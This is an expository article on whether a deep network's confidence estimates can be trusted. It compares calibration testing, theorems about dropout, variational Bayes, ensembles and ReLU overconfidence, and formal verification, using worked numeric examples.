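# Theory, testing and formal verification as grounds for trusting a deep network's confidence

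## What a network's confidence claims and how the claim can be justified

A neural network that classifies inputs usually outputs a probability along with its answer. For one frame from a car's camera, it might output "pedestrian" with probability 0.9. The car can fall back on its other sensors when this probability is low, and a hospital can send an uncertain diagnosis to a doctor. Both uses require the probabilities to be correct in some sense, but the network computes them the same way whether or not they are correct.

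Three kinds of evidence can support a network's confidence in an answer, such as 0.9. The first is a theorem about the method that produced the number. The second is a record of tests comparing the network's probabilities with the right answers on many examples. The third is formal verification, a mathematical proof, usually found by a program, that a particular network has a specified property for every input in a specified set. What each can establish depends on what the 0.9 means.

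### Confidence and calibration

Most classifiers compute their probabilities with the softmax function. The last layer of the network gives each of the $K$ classes a score $z_k$, called a logit, and softmax turns the scores into positive numbers that add up to one:

$$p_k = \frac{\exp(z_k)}{\sum_{j=1}^{K}\exp(z_j)}.$$

The *confidence* of a prediction is the probability that the classifier assigns to its chosen answer, usually the largest $p_k$. Softmax guarantees that the outputs are nonnegative and sum to 1, but not that they match how often the network is right.

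*Calibration* is that match. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, illustrate it with 100 predictions that all have confidence 0.8: 80 of them should be correct. If $\hat{Y}$ is the network's answer, $Y$ the true label and $\hat{P}$ the confidence, a perfectly calibrated network satisfies

$$\mathbb{P}(\hat{Y}=Y \mid \hat{P}=p) = p \quad \text{for every } p \in [0,1].$$

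The probability is taken over the whole population of inputs and labels, so a confidence of 0.9 is the claim that nine in ten of all the frames that receive 0.9 contain what the network named. The claim is about the group of frames, since any single frame either contains a pedestrian or does not.

Nobody can check the equation directly, because confidence varies continuously and a finite test set may hold only one prediction at exactly 0.9. The usual substitute sorts predictions into bins $B_1,\dots,B_M$ by confidence. *Expected calibration error* (ECE) is the average gap between mean confidence and the share of correct answers in a bin, where each bin counts in proportion to its size:

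$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr|.$$

In an invented example, a detector makes ten predictions of "pedestrian" or "no pedestrian", which we group by confidence into five bins of width 0.2. The lowest two bins are empty because confidence here is the larger of the two class probabilities, which is never below 0.5.

| Bin | Confidences (× = wrong answer) | Mean confidence | Share correct | Gap |
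|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 0.52, 0.58 | 0.55 | 1.00 | 0.45 |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 0.64 ×, 0.68, 0.74 ×, 0.78 | 0.71 | 0.50 | 0.21 |
| 0.8 to 1.0 | 0.86, 0.90 ×, 0.94, 0.98 | 0.92 | 0.75 | 0.17 |

The ECE is $0.2 \times 0.45 + 0.4 \times 0.21 + 0.4 \times 0.17 = 0.242$, or about 24 percentage points. This figure depends on the bins. With one bin for all ten predictions, mean confidence is 0.762, accuracy is 0.7 and the ECE drops to 0.062, because the underconfident pair near 0.55 cancels much of the overconfidence elsewhere. The largest gap in the table comes from only two predictions.

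The *Brier score* needs no bins. It is the mean squared difference between the predicted probabilities and what happened. Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016), in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, write it for one prediction as

$$\mathrm{BS} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}(t_k - p_k)^2,$$

where $t_k$ is 1 for the true class and 0 for the others. With two classes this comes to $(1-p)^2$ for a right answer with confidence $p$, and $p^2$ for a wrong one. The mistake at 0.90 therefore costs 0.81, the correct answer at 0.98 costs 0.0004, and the ten predictions average 0.235. Lower is better.

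Real networks can be badly miscalibrated. Guo and colleagues, using 15 bins, found ECEs that typically lay between 4% and 10% in the image and text classifiers they trained in 2017. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, a five-layer network of an older design had an ECE of 4.85%, while a more accurate 110-layer ResNet had one of 16.53%. Their explanation is that once a large network classifies nearly all its training examples correctly, it can still lower the training loss by raising its confidence. That extra confidence carries over to new inputs, on which the network is less accurate. They do not claim causation. These figures are for the networks of 2017, and *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) examined the question for newer families.

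### What a group statistic leaves out

A useless estimator can have a low ECE. If the detector attaches 0.7 to each of its ten answers and seven are right, all ten fall in one bin and the ECE is exactly zero. But right and wrong answers then have the same confidence, so it cannot help anyone decide which frames to check with another sensor. A detector that attaches 0.9 to the seven right answers and 0.6 to the three wrong ones has an ECE of 0.25, slightly worse than the original's 0.242, but a threshold at 0.8 would catch every mistake.

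The Brier score reverses this ranking, with 0.21 for the constant and a better 0.115 for the informative detector. It is a proper scoring rule, meaning that its expected value is best only when the predicted probabilities equal the true ones. Even so, the constant scores better than the original detector, which gets 0.235.

*Tailored Uncertainty Estimation for Deep Learning Systems* (Sicking, Akila and colleagues, 2022), a guide to choosing and testing estimators by researchers from Fraunhofer and Volkswagen, gives the same warning about constant estimates. It also warns that, across a dataset, underconfidence in harmless scenes can offset and hide overconfidence in dangerous ones. This can happen even within a single bin. Suppose a detector assigns confidence 0.9 to 100 frames, and is right on all 80 daylight frames but only 10 of the 20 night frames. It is right on 90 of the 100 frames,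 so calibration at 0.9 is perfect, even though it is right only half the time at night. Measuring ECE separately on night frames would expose the problem, but only if the testers thought to do so and had enough labelled night frames.

A network's confidence is hard to check because data rarely come with labels for the true uncertainty. An annotator can label a frame "pedestrian" but cannot record that the correct probability was 0.83. Most quality measures therefore pool many predictions and compare them with their outcomes. The exceptions are mostly artificial. For example, Lakshminarayanan and colleagues use a toy problem with 20 points on the curve $y=x^3$ plus noise of known size, so the right spread is known. Some scores apply to a single prediction, such as the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the true label. Sicking and colleagues call that score a hybrid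 because it mixes the quality of the answer with the quality of the confidence.

Some estimators output a set of labels or an interval instead of a single probability. The corresponding measure is *coverage*, the probability that the set or interval contains the true answer. A set of all possible labels trivially has coverage 1 but gives the user no information, so anyone who reports coverage also has to report the size of the sets.

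### Where uncertainty comes from

Two detectors can both output 0.9 for different reasons. *A Survey of Uncertainty in Deep Neural Networks* (Gawlikowski, Njieutcheu Tassi and colleagues, 2021) lists five causes of uncertainty in a prediction: the variability of the real world, noise in measurements and labels, a badly chosen network structure, accidents of training, and inputs from outside the task. Researchers usually divide uncertainty into two kinds. *Aleatoric* uncertainty comes from noise or missing information in the data. If a sensor records only temperature, a city and a forest can give the same reading, and more training won't help the network tell them apart. *Epistemic* uncertainty comes from lack of data or knowledge, and better data or a better model can reduce it. In the camera frame, fog would cause aleatoric uncertainty, and a carnival costume absent from the training pictures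 would cause epistemic uncertainty.

Epistemic uncertainty should grow under *distribution shift*, a difference between the data a network learned from and the data it meets in use. An extreme case is an *out-of-distribution* input, which is of a kind absent from the training data, such as a picture of a bird for a network that knows only cats and dogs. Given that picture, softmax still produces probabilities for "cat" and "dog" that sum to one. In practice, aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty are hard to tell apart because, as Sicking and colleagues note, training sets are very sparse samples of high-dimensional spaces.

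### How the main estimators work

An *uncertainty estimator* is any mechanism that attaches a probability, variance, interval or set of answers to a prediction. The plain softmax output takes the least computation, and *temperature scaling* corrects it after training by dividing all logits by one positive number $T$, the temperature, before softmax. An engineer chooses the $T$ that gives held-out data the highest likelihood. A temperature above 1 makes the probabilities more even. Scaling never changes their order, so the network gives the same answers. On the 110-layer ResNet, Guo and colleagues cut the ECE from 16.53% to 1.26% with this single parameter. They assumed that the held-out data and the test data came from the same distribution.

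Such rescaling does not address an objection from Gal and Ghahramani (2015), in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*. A trained network is a single function. Far from its training data, it extrapolates, and softmax can turn an extrapolated logit into a probability near 1 with no data to justify it. Their remedy, *Monte Carlo dropout*, builds on dropout, a training technique that sets randomly chosen units to zero at each step. Without changing the trained network, Gal and Ghahramani leave dropout on at prediction time, run the same input through the network many times, and take the average output as the prediction and the spread as a measure of uncertainty.

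*Variational Bayesian networks* treat the weights as uncertain. Ideally one would compute the posterior, the distribution over weights given the data, and average predictions over it, but this is intractable for a network of practical size. In *Weight Uncertainty in Neural Networks*, Blundell, Cornebise and colleagues (2015) give each weight a bell curve with its own mean and width, and train these to bring the resulting distribution as close as possible to the posterior, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. This roughly doubles the number of parameters. The network predicts by averaging over sampled weights.

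A *deep ensemble* averages the probabilities of several ordinary networks, five by default in the recipe of Lakshminarayanan and colleagues. Each network starts from different random weights and sees the whole training set in a different order. Training pushes the networks to agree only on familiar inputs, so on unfamiliar inputs their outputs tend to diverge and the average becomes less confident.

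*Evidential networks* are designed to get the same information from one pass through one network. The last layer outputs the parameters of a distribution over possible sets of class probabilities, rather than a single set. A narrower distribution represents more evidence. Sicking and colleagues mention deep evidential regression, the version for numerical predictions, as a method that makes it comparatively easy to split uncertainty into its aleatoric and epistemic parts. These single-pass methods add almost no computation, while dropout and ensembles require more with every extra pass or member.

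### The argument for joint support

Sicking and colleagues sort the requirements an engineer might consider when choosing an estimator into ten categories. Most are familiar, such as calibration, low overhead and technical simplicity. One, which they call "argumentatively substantiated", concerns the reasons for believing in the estimator's mechanism. They argue that theoretical justification helps engineers understand an estimator better and so predict its behaviour more confidently, including on untested data. Many experiments make it less likely that the estimator has an undiscovered structural weakness. For critical uses, they conclude that engineers should prefer algorithms with both kinds of support.

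Deep networks are hard to test, which strengthens the case for justifying their confidence with theory, since a theorem could cover inputs that no test set includes. Engineers can test a car or a conventional program part by part because each part has a known role. The layers of a network have no such separate roles, so a tester must treat the network as one unit. Its inputs may have a million dimensions, and small changes to an input can alter the output sharply, so good results at two test points are weak evidence about the points between them.

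But a theorem applies only when its assumptions hold, and experiments have to help check them. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues observe that the uncertainty from a Bayesian network depends on how rough the approximation is and on whether the prior, the distribution over weights before any data, is sensible. They add that even exact Bayesian averaging comes with no guarantee under distribution shift. A Bayesian estimator may therefore be mathematically sound and still give wrong probabilities on a foggy road if its training data came from clear ones.

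Sicking and colleagues' argument is an engineering judgement. They do not compare estimators that have both kinds of support with estimators that have only one, so they do not show that the first group fails less often. Their measure of empirical support is also generous. They count Monte Carlo dropout and deep ensembles among the most established methods because both have many publications and open-source implementations. Popularity is weak evidence against hidden weaknesses, since a hundred papers that run the same method on the same few datasets will all miss any problem those datasets do not expose. Varied tests designed to make the estimator fail would be stronger evidence.

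They write that theoretical work should eventually lead to verification of network-based estimates. They cite *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* by Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019), which studies proofs about a network's resistance to adversarial attacks, small deliberate changes to an input that cause errors. Salman and colleagues verify robustness rather than the quality of a confidence estimate, so the citation points to a direction of research more than to a result about uncertainty. Their paper also reports a barrier to tight proofs for a large class of methods.

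### What a proof can be about

"Theoretical support" can mean a proof about a method in general, a procedure applied to sampled data, or one trained network. These kinds of proof are easy to confuse, and they support the network's 0.9 confidence on the camera frame in different ways.

Under Gal and Ghahramani's derivation, training any network with dropout before every weight layer amounts to approximate Bayesian inference in a deep Gaussian process, a probabilistic model over functions. This is a result about the method, and it holds before anyone chooses a dataset or trains a network. It connects two training objectives and does not involve how often the network is correct. It therefore explains where a confidence of 0.9 comes from, but does not prove that nine in ten frames marked 0.9 contain a pedestrian.

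*Conformal prediction* is a procedure with a proven guarantee. It uses held-out examples with known labels to set a threshold, then outputs every label that passes it for each new input. If the held-out examples and the new input come from the same source, these sets contain the true label with at least a chosen probability, such as 90%. The guarantee holds even if the network is poor, though the sets will be larger. The 90% is an average over random draws of both the held-out data and the new frame. It doesn't guarantee 90% coverage for the particular frame a car is processing or for night frames as a group, and the guarantee can fail when the source of the data changes.

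A proof about one trained network starts from fixed weights and a stated set of inputs, such as all frames in which each pixel's brightness differs from that in the camera frame by at most 1%. The verifier then computes bounds on the outputs that hold for every input in the set. A proved bound on an output, or on a statistic of many outputs, is called a *certificate*, though some certificates hold only with a stated high probability. Salman and colleagues distinguish exact verifiers, whose running time grows exponentially, from relaxed ones, which are fast but sometimes fail to prove a property the network has.

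Suppose a verifier proves that the confidence in "pedestrian" stays between 0.85 and 0.95 for every frame in a set. The proof needs no assumption about where the frames came from, and it doesn't use the true label. If the object is actually a letterbox, the proof is still valid, even though the network is confidently wrong on every frame. To certify calibration or coverage, a verifier needs labelled examples as well as the weights, and the result applies only to those examples unless a statistical argument extends it to new ones.

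## Theorems about dropout, variational Bayes, ensembles and ReLU networks

### What a Bayesian derivation justifies

A Bayesian network rests on two assumptions: a model, which gives the probability of the data for any setting $\theta$ of the weights, and a prior $p(\theta)$ over those settings. Given data $\mathcal{D}$, Bayes' rule determines the posterior, and the prediction for a new input $x$ is an average over it:

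$$p(\theta \mid \mathcal{D}) \propto p(\mathcal{D} \mid \theta)\,p(\theta), \qquad p(y \mid x, \mathcal{D}) = \int p(y \mid x, \theta)\,p(\theta \mid \mathcal{D})\,d\theta.$$

If the true weights came from the prior and the data from the model, this average would be the correct probability of $y$ given everything observed. Over many such draws, nine in ten of the answers with confidence 0.9 would be right. This guarantee holds for the exact average under a correct prior and model, but a real network computes only an approximation of that average.

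*Variational inference* approximates the posterior by choosing a convenient family of distributions and looking for the member $q$ closest to the posterior in Kullback–Leibler divergence. This amounts to maximising the *evidence lower bound*, or ELBO:

$$\mathcal{L}(q) = \sum_{n=1}^{N} \mathbb{E}_{q}\bigl[\log p(y_n \mid x_n, \theta)\bigr] - \mathrm{KL}\bigl(q(\theta)\,\|\,p(\theta)\bigr).$$

The sum rewards fit to the data, and the last term penalises distance from the prior. Distributions made of independent bell curves, like those in Blundell and colleagues' networks, form the *mean-field Gaussian* family. In the family used by Monte Carlo dropout, a random switch either keeps a unit's outgoing weights at their trained values or sets them to zero.

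The approximation can fail because no member of the family is close to the posterior, or because training doesn't find one that is. Foong, Burt and colleagues (2019) examine both possibilities in *On the Expressiveness of Approximate Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks*. They compare predictions rather than weights, since a distribution over weights matters to a user only through its predictions.

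### Uncertainty between two clusters of data

Suppose a network learns a function of one number $x$ from examples near $x=-1$ and $x=1$. Many curves fit both clusters but differ between them, so a graph of the network's uncertainty should be low at each cluster and have a hump in between. Foong and colleagues prove that a network with one hidden layer can't produce much of a hump with either family.

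Their theorems apply to fully connected networks with a single numerical output $f(x)$ and ReLU units. A ReLU unit with input $a$ outputs $\max(0,a)$. Let $\mathbb{V}[f(x)]$ be the variance of the output when the weights are drawn from the approximate posterior.

For the mean-field family, take two inputs $p$ and $q$ whose connecting line passes through the origin, and a point $r$ on that line closer to the origin than either. Then

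$$\mathbb{V}[f(r)] \le \mathbb{V}[f(p)] + \mathbb{V}[f(q)].$$

The same bound holds if the line crosses, at a right angle, a plane on which one input coordinate is zero, and $r$ is closer to that plane than $p$ and $q$ are. These conditions are easy to meet when the data are centred on the origin. For dropout, $\mathbb{V}[f(x)]$ is a convex function of $x$ if the inputs themselves are never dropped, so the variance on any line segment never exceeds the larger of its values at the two ends.

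In the example, suppose the standard deviation is 0.1 at both clusters, a variance of 0.01. Between the clusters, the mean-field variance can't exceed 0.02, a standard deviation of 0.14, and the dropout standard deviation can't exceed 0.1. If the curves that fit the data actually have a standard deviation of 1.0 at $x=0$, either method would understate the uncertainty there by a factor of at least seven.

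The proof for dropout is short. Since dropout leaves the first layer's weights fixed here, the only randomness is in the output weights $w_i$, which vary independently, and in the output bias $b$. Independent variances add, so if $a_i(x)$ is the input to hidden unit $i$,

$$\mathbb{V}[f(x)] = \sum_i \mathbb{V}[w_i]\,\max(0, a_i(x))^2 + \mathbb{V}[b].$$

Each $a_i(x)$ is a straight line in $x$, so the square of its positive part is zero on one side of a point and a rising half-parabola on the other. Some of these half-parabolas rise to the right and others to the left. Their sum can have a valley or a flat floor but never a hump, because none of them bends downwards. Correlated output weights could add negative terms and so allow a hump, but neither family has such correlations.

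In the mean-field case the first layer's weights also vary, which adds a second term to the variance. This term isn't convex, but Foong and colleagues show that it is restricted enough to give the weaker bound above.

The proofs use only the shape of the families, so a better optimiser, regulariser or prior cannot remove the limit. Foong and colleagues illustrated this by training networks with 50 hidden units directly to reproduce a variance curve with a hump, without a Bayesian objective. The fitted variance was too low near the origin and too high away from it.

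When the predictive variance doesn't rise between clusters of data, the approximation isn't always at fault. In Bayesian linear regression, for instance, even the exact posterior gives a convex variance. Foong and colleagues therefore used two references for the exact answer: Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a slow but accurate sampling method, and the Gaussian process that a Bayesian network approaches as its hidden layers widen. On a regression problem with two clusters of inputs, the references agreed almost perfectly, and their predictions were markedly more uncertain between the clusters than at them. Mean-field inference and dropout gave predictions that were as confident in the gap as near the data.

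### Deeper networks

The limit disappears with a second hidden layer, and most networks in use have many hidden layers. Foong and colleagues prove that, for any continuous mean function $g$ and any continuous, non-negative variance function $h$ on a closed and bounded region, each family contains a two-hidden-layer network that matches $g$ and $h$ as closely as one likes.

The mean-field construction puts two units in the second hidden layer. One outputs $g$, shifted to stay positive, and has an almost fixed outgoing weight of 1. The other outputs $\sqrt{h}$, and its outgoing weight has mean 0 and variance 1, so it adds nothing to the mean and exactly $h$ to the variance. The construction may need very wide layers, and it controls only the mean and variance at each input, not how outputs at different inputs vary together. It also fails for dropout when inputs are also dropped.

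This theorem proves that good approximations exist, but not that training finds them. To check whether it does, Foong and colleagues trained networks of different depths with 50 units per layer and divided the Gaussian process's standard deviation by the network's at 300 points on a line through the two clusters. A ratio of 1 would mean agreement. Between the clusters, both methods were often overconfident by a factor of about ten, and extra layers did not help. They then started training from weights that already produced a suitable hump, and maximising the ELBO removed it. So the objective is at least partly the cause, and a better search for its maximum wouldn't be enough.

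They also measured how much this hurt performance in a task that depends on uncertainty. In *active learning*, a model chooses which examples to have labelled. Here it always chose the one with the highest predictive variance. The data came from a naval propulsion dataset with 14 inputs and 11,934 examples. Each model began with five random examples and added 50 more. The table gives its final test error, first with active selection and then with random selection. A model that always predicted the average would score about 1.

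| Method | 1 hidden layer | 2 layers | 3 layers | 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian process | 0.04 / 0.12 | 0.04 / 0.13 | 0.04 / 0.15 | 0.05 / 0.16 |
| Mean-field | 0.94 / 0.15 | 0.46 / 0.23 | 0.35 / 0.28 | 0.31 / 0.32 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.69 / 0.22 | 0.36 / 0.35 | 0.38 / 0.43 | 0.45 / 0.47 |

With one hidden layer, choosing by the network's own uncertainty was much worse than choosing at random. The mean-field network chose no points from the clusters nearest the origin, as expected from the theorem. Deeper networks did less badly, but none came close to the Gaussian process's threefold gain. Foong and colleagues picked this dataset because they had already seen approximate Bayesian networks fail on it, so the results show how the fault can matter but don't measure how often it does.

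The evidence also comes mostly from small regression problems with few inputs, where new points often fall between old ones. A new photograph with thousands of pixels rarely lies near a straight line between two training images. Foong and colleagues mention a 2020 argument by Farquhar and colleagues that the mean-field family becomes less restrictive with depth. Farquhar's group judged approximations partly by image classification performance, which can be good even when the predictions differ from those of the exact posterior.

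### Dropout as data accumulate

Another reason dropout did badly on the naval data is that it stayed uncertain about clusters it had already sampled heavily. *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer, 2018) proves a result that makes this behaviour unsurprising. The paper is about agents that explore an unfamiliar environment, which must become less uncertain about what they have seen many times.

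Training with dropout minimises the average loss over the examples plus a regulariser. If every example appears a thousand times instead of once, the average is the same, so the best weights are the same. The dropout rate is a fixed setting, so the distribution of predictions is also the same, whatever the network's depth or width.

A made-up model with one weight shows how dropout differs from exact Bayesian inference. Every example has input 1 and target 1, the noise has variance 1, and the prior on the weight is a standard normal. After $n$ independent observations, the exact posterior has standard deviation $1/\sqrt{n+1}$, which is 0.71 after one observation and 0.10 after a hundred. Training the same model with a dropout rate of one half and no regulariser gives an optimal weight of 1, so the model predicts 1 half the time and 0 the other half. The standard deviation of its predictions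 is therefore 0.5 regardless of the number of observations.

Osband and colleagues concede that their lemma is somewhat contrived. It assumes exact minimisation, a fixed dropout rate and a fixed regulariser. Foong and colleagues point out that under the Bayesian reading of dropout, the regulariser should weaken as data accumulate. But this doesn't fix the one-weight model, because a weaker penalty lets the trained weight grow towards 1, and the spread grows with it towards 0.5.

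Dropout's defenders accept the problem and respond by changing the rate. In *Concrete Dropout*, Gal, Hron and Kendall (2017) call the behaviour at a fixed rate a degeneracy, because the network can then reduce its uncertainty only by shrinking weights that it needs to fit the data. They learn the rate instead, using an objective in which the prior's penalty contains an entropy term that pushes the rate towards one half, more strongly in larger layers. The penalty is divided by the number of examples, so it matters less with more data and the rate can fall. Gradient descent can't adjust the rate directly because a unit is either on or off, so they replace the on/off switch with a smooth random variable that is usually close to 0 or 1.

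They tested the method on a straight line with added noise of standard deviation 1, using three hidden layers of 1,024 units. As the data grew from 10 points to 10,000, the learned rates fell from near 0.5 to between 0.2 and 0.4, and the epistemic uncertainty also fell. The estimated noise approached the correct value of 1.

*Deep Insights*, a chapter of Gal's 2016 doctoral thesis, proves that in Bayesian linear regression the best dropout rate tends to zero as the data grow without limit, so the approximate posterior shrinks to a single point. In the one-weight model above, the average error equals the dropout rate once the weight is at its best value, so the best rate is zero.

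The linear proof applies to a setting quite different from a deep network with a finite dataset. Osband and colleagues note that Concrete Dropout has no guarantee of how fast it improves or how far it remains from exact inference. Gal's chapter reports mixed results from optimising the dropout rate. In one four-layer network, the ELBO was higher at a rate of 0.5 than with no dropout, but predictions on test data were worse. With other assumed noise levels, the ELBO and the test results improved together. One explanation he considers is that the ELBO is sometimes too loose a bound for choosing between rates.

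Learning the dropout rate addresses Osband's objection much better than it addresses Foong's. The variance of a one-hidden-layer dropout network is convex in the input at every rate, so even a perfectly tuned rate can't make the variance peak between two clusters of data.

### ReLU classifiers far from their data

The theorems so far describe the spread of predictions when weights vary. For ordinary classifiers with one fixed set of weights, *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves that confidence nearly always tends to 1 as the input moves away from the origin.

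A ReLU network divides the input space into finitely many regions with flat sides, and within each region the logits are a linear function plus a constant, $Vx + a$. As an input $x$ is scaled by a growing number $\alpha$, the point $\alpha x$ moves outwards along a ray and, because there are finitely many regions, eventually enters one and never leaves. There the logits are $\alpha Vx + a$, and the gaps between them grow linearly with $\alpha$. Softmax depends only on those gaps, so the probability of the leading class tends to 1. The theorem requires that no two rows of $V$ are identical in any region, and it holds for almost every input $x$.

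In an invented detector with one input, the logit for "pedestrian" is $\max(0,x)$, the logit for "no pedestrian" is always 1, and all the training data lie between 0 and 3. For positive $x$ the gap between the logits is $x-1$, which gives a confidence of 0.88 at $x=3$, 0.993 at $x=6$ and 0.99995 at $x=11$. Confidence therefore approaches 1 as $x$ increases beyond the training data. For negative $x$ both logits are constant and the confidence stays at 0.73. The condition on $V$ excludes this exception, which Hein and colleagues consider very unlikely in a network with normal training.

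Temperature scaling only moves the problem to larger $x$. With a temperature of 2, the detector reaches 0.993 confidence at $x=11$ instead of $x=6$. Rejecting low-confidence inputs doesn't catch these inputs either, because their confidence is high.

Unlike ReLU networks, radial basis function networks have low confidence far from the training data. Each logit is a sum of bumps centred on the training examples. Far from all the examples, every bump is close to zero, so the logits are nearly equal and each of the $K$ classes gets a probability close to $1/K$. Hein and colleagues prove this too, and give an explicit distance beyond which it holds.

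Hein and colleagues' theorem for ReLU networks holds at any depth and width and covers convolutional and residual layers. It doesn't directly cover many real uses, because their inputs have a limited range. Pixel brightness, for example, lies between 0 and 1, so a camera frame can't be multiplied by 100, and Hein and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem doesn't apply directly to images. The theorem also requires piecewise linear logits, which excludes transformers because their attention layers multiply quantities that depend on the input.

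### Adding uncertainty to the weights

Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020), in *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks*, prove that a bell-curve distribution over the weights keeps far-away confidence below a limit less than 1. It is enough to put this distribution on the last layer alone. Let $\phi$ be the outputs of the layer before it, and let the last layer's weights have mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$. For two classes, a standard approximation to the average prediction gives confidence $\sigma(|z|)$, where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ and

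$$z = \frac{\mu^{\top}\phi}{\sqrt{1 + \tfrac{\pi}{8}\,\phi^{\top}\Sigma\,\phi}}.$$

As the input moves outwards, the numerator and the square root both grow in proportion to distance, so their ratio levels off. The limiting confidence is at most

$$\sigma\!\left(\frac{\|\mu\|}{\sqrt{\tfrac{\pi}{8}\,\lambda_{\min}(\Sigma)}}\right),$$

where $\lambda_{\min}(\Sigma)$ is the smallest eigenvalue of the covariance, which is the variance in the direction where the weights are most certain. To apply this to the detector, let its two features be $\max(0,x)$ and a constant 1, with mean weights 1 and −1, and give each weight an independent variance of 1.

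| Input $x$ | Plain softmax | Temperature 2 | Uncertain last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 (edge of the data) | 0.881 | 0.731 | 0.711 |
| 6 | 0.993 | 0.924 | 0.781 |
| 11 | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.807 |
| 101 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.829 |

The last column levels off at 0.83, and the theorem's bound for this detector is 0.91. The repair therefore stops confidence from approaching 1. But the detector is still more confident at $x=101$ than at the edge of its training data, when it should be less confident. A bound below 1 is much weaker than a proof that the network becomes uncertain when it should.

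The bound depends on the covariance of the weights. If the weights had a variance of 0.01 instead of 1, the bound would be too close to 1 to be useful. Raising the prior variance widens the distribution over weights, but Kristiadi and colleagues warn that this also lowers confidence on familiar inputs, where high confidence may be justified.

Despite the paper's title, the proof applies to any wide enough bell curve over the weights, whether or not it is a posterior. Engineers mostly use a *Laplace approximation*, which centres the bell curve on the trained weights and takes its width from the curvature of the training objective. They can add this to a finished network without retraining. With two classes and the approximation above, the class the network predicts doesn't change.

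The version for all layers also treats the network's output as linear in its weights, which isn't true of a real deep network. Both theorems cover only two classes, and the evidence for more classes is experimental.

In a follow-up later that year, *An Infinite-Feature Extension for Bayesian ReLU Nets That Fixes Their Asymptotic Overconfidence*, Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020) trace the remaining overconfidence to the output's variance. It grows only with the square of the distance from the data, so the standard deviation grows no faster than the average logit. They add a Gaussian process, equivalent to infinitely many extra ReLU features, whose variance grows with the cube of the distance. The standard deviation then outgrows the average logit, and confidence far from the data falls to its minimum, one half for two classes. The process can be added to an already trained Bayesian ReLU network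 and leaves its predictions near the data almost unchanged.

*Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) proves such a bound without a distribution over weights, for ordinary networks with an added class that receives most of the probability far from the data.

### What the spread of an ensemble measures

Hein's theorem also applies to deep ensembles, because it holds for each member separately. Far along a ray, each member assigns nearly all its probability to one class, so the average probability a five-member ensemble gives each class tends to the fraction of members that favor it. If all five agree, the ensemble's confidence tends to 1. Only disagreement among the members prevents this overconfidence, which leaves the theoretical question of what that disagreement measures.

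Researchers usually take the spread of an ensemble's predictions as a measure of epistemic uncertainty, because with unlimited data all members should agree. The one-weight model shows how this can fail. Without dropout or a regulariser, every member trained on targets of 1 ends with a weight of exactly 1, whatever its starting point. The spread is therefore zero after a single observation, although the exact posterior's standard deviation is 0.71.

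Osband and colleagues show how to repair an ensemble in the linear case. Before training each member, add fresh noise to the targets and draw a random weight $\tilde{w}$ from the prior. Then penalise the member for moving away from $\tilde{w}$. In the one-weight model, a member trained on noisy targets $\tilde{y}_1,\dots,\tilde{y}_n$ ends at

$$w = \frac{\tilde{y}_1 + \cdots + \tilde{y}_n + \tilde{w}}{n+1}.$$

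All $n+1$ terms in the numerator have variance 1, so $w$ has variance $(n+1)/(n+1)^2 = 1/(n+1)$, the same as the posterior's. Osband and colleagues prove that in any linear model with bell-curve noise and prior, each member trained this way is an exact sample from the posterior. For deep networks, they add a fixed random network to each member's output and train only the rest. The proof doesn't cover deep networks, and they describe their linear results as sanity checks. An ordinary deep ensemble has neither the added noise nor the fixed random network, so the guarantee doesn't apply to it even in the linear case.

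Another attempt to justify ensembles uses kernels, which measure how similar two inputs are under a model. It replaces the network with a *random feature model*, which has one layer of $D$ fixed random features and trains only the output weights. As $D$ grows, such a model approaches a kernel regression, whose predictions depend on the features only through the kernel. Ensemble members with different random features represent networks with different random starting weights. Theorists often also assume that the features behave like draws from a Gaussian process. Dern, Cunningham and Pleiss (2024), in *Theoretical Limitations of Ensembles in the Age of Overparameterization*, show how much the justification depends on this assumption.

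They study models with more features than the number $N$ of training examples. Like most modern networks, these are *overparameterized* and can fit every training example exactly. For members trained without a regulariser, the average over infinitely many of them equals, at every input, the prediction of a single model with infinitely many features. The variance among members at an input $x$ is therefore

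$$\mathbb{V}[h(x)] = \mathbb{E}\bigl[(h(x) - h_\infty(x))^2\bigr],$$

where $h$ is a member and $h_\infty$ is the infinitely wide model. In words, the spread measures how much a prediction would be expected to change if the model were much larger. That is a different quantity from how much it would change with more data.

With Gaussian features, the two are related. The variance then becomes

$$\mathbb{V}[h(x)] = r_\perp^2(x)\,\frac{\|h_\infty\|^2}{D-N-1},$$

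where $r_\perp^2(x)$ is the posterior variance of a Gaussian process, a standard measure of uncertainty from limited data, and $\|h_\infty\|$ measures the complexity of the fitted function. The ensemble then ranks inputs from least to most uncertain exactly as the Gaussian process does. But even in this favourable case the scale depends on $D$. With six training examples, going from 200 features to 1,000 divides the variance by about five, although the members have learned from exactly the same data. The raw variance would still need rescaling before anyone could read it as a Bayesian uncertainty.

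Without the Gaussian assumption, even the ranking can be wrong. A ReLU feature's values on enough training inputs determine its value on a new input, so the independence behind the formula no longer holds. In an experiment with six examples and 200 ReLU features, Dern and colleagues found that the ensemble's variance differed greatly from the Gaussian process's across the range of inputs.

These results fit earlier experiments on real networks. Dern and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Abe and colleagues, which found that on both familiar and unfamiliar data, the predictions of an ensemble, such as four ResNet-18 networks, closely match those of a single network about four times as wide. Dern and colleagues also trained ensembles of small networks on 12,000 examples of Californian house prices. These ensembles had about the same error as single larger networks with the same total number of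 parameters.

The theory is for regression with fixed features, whereas deep networks learn their features and are often classifiers.

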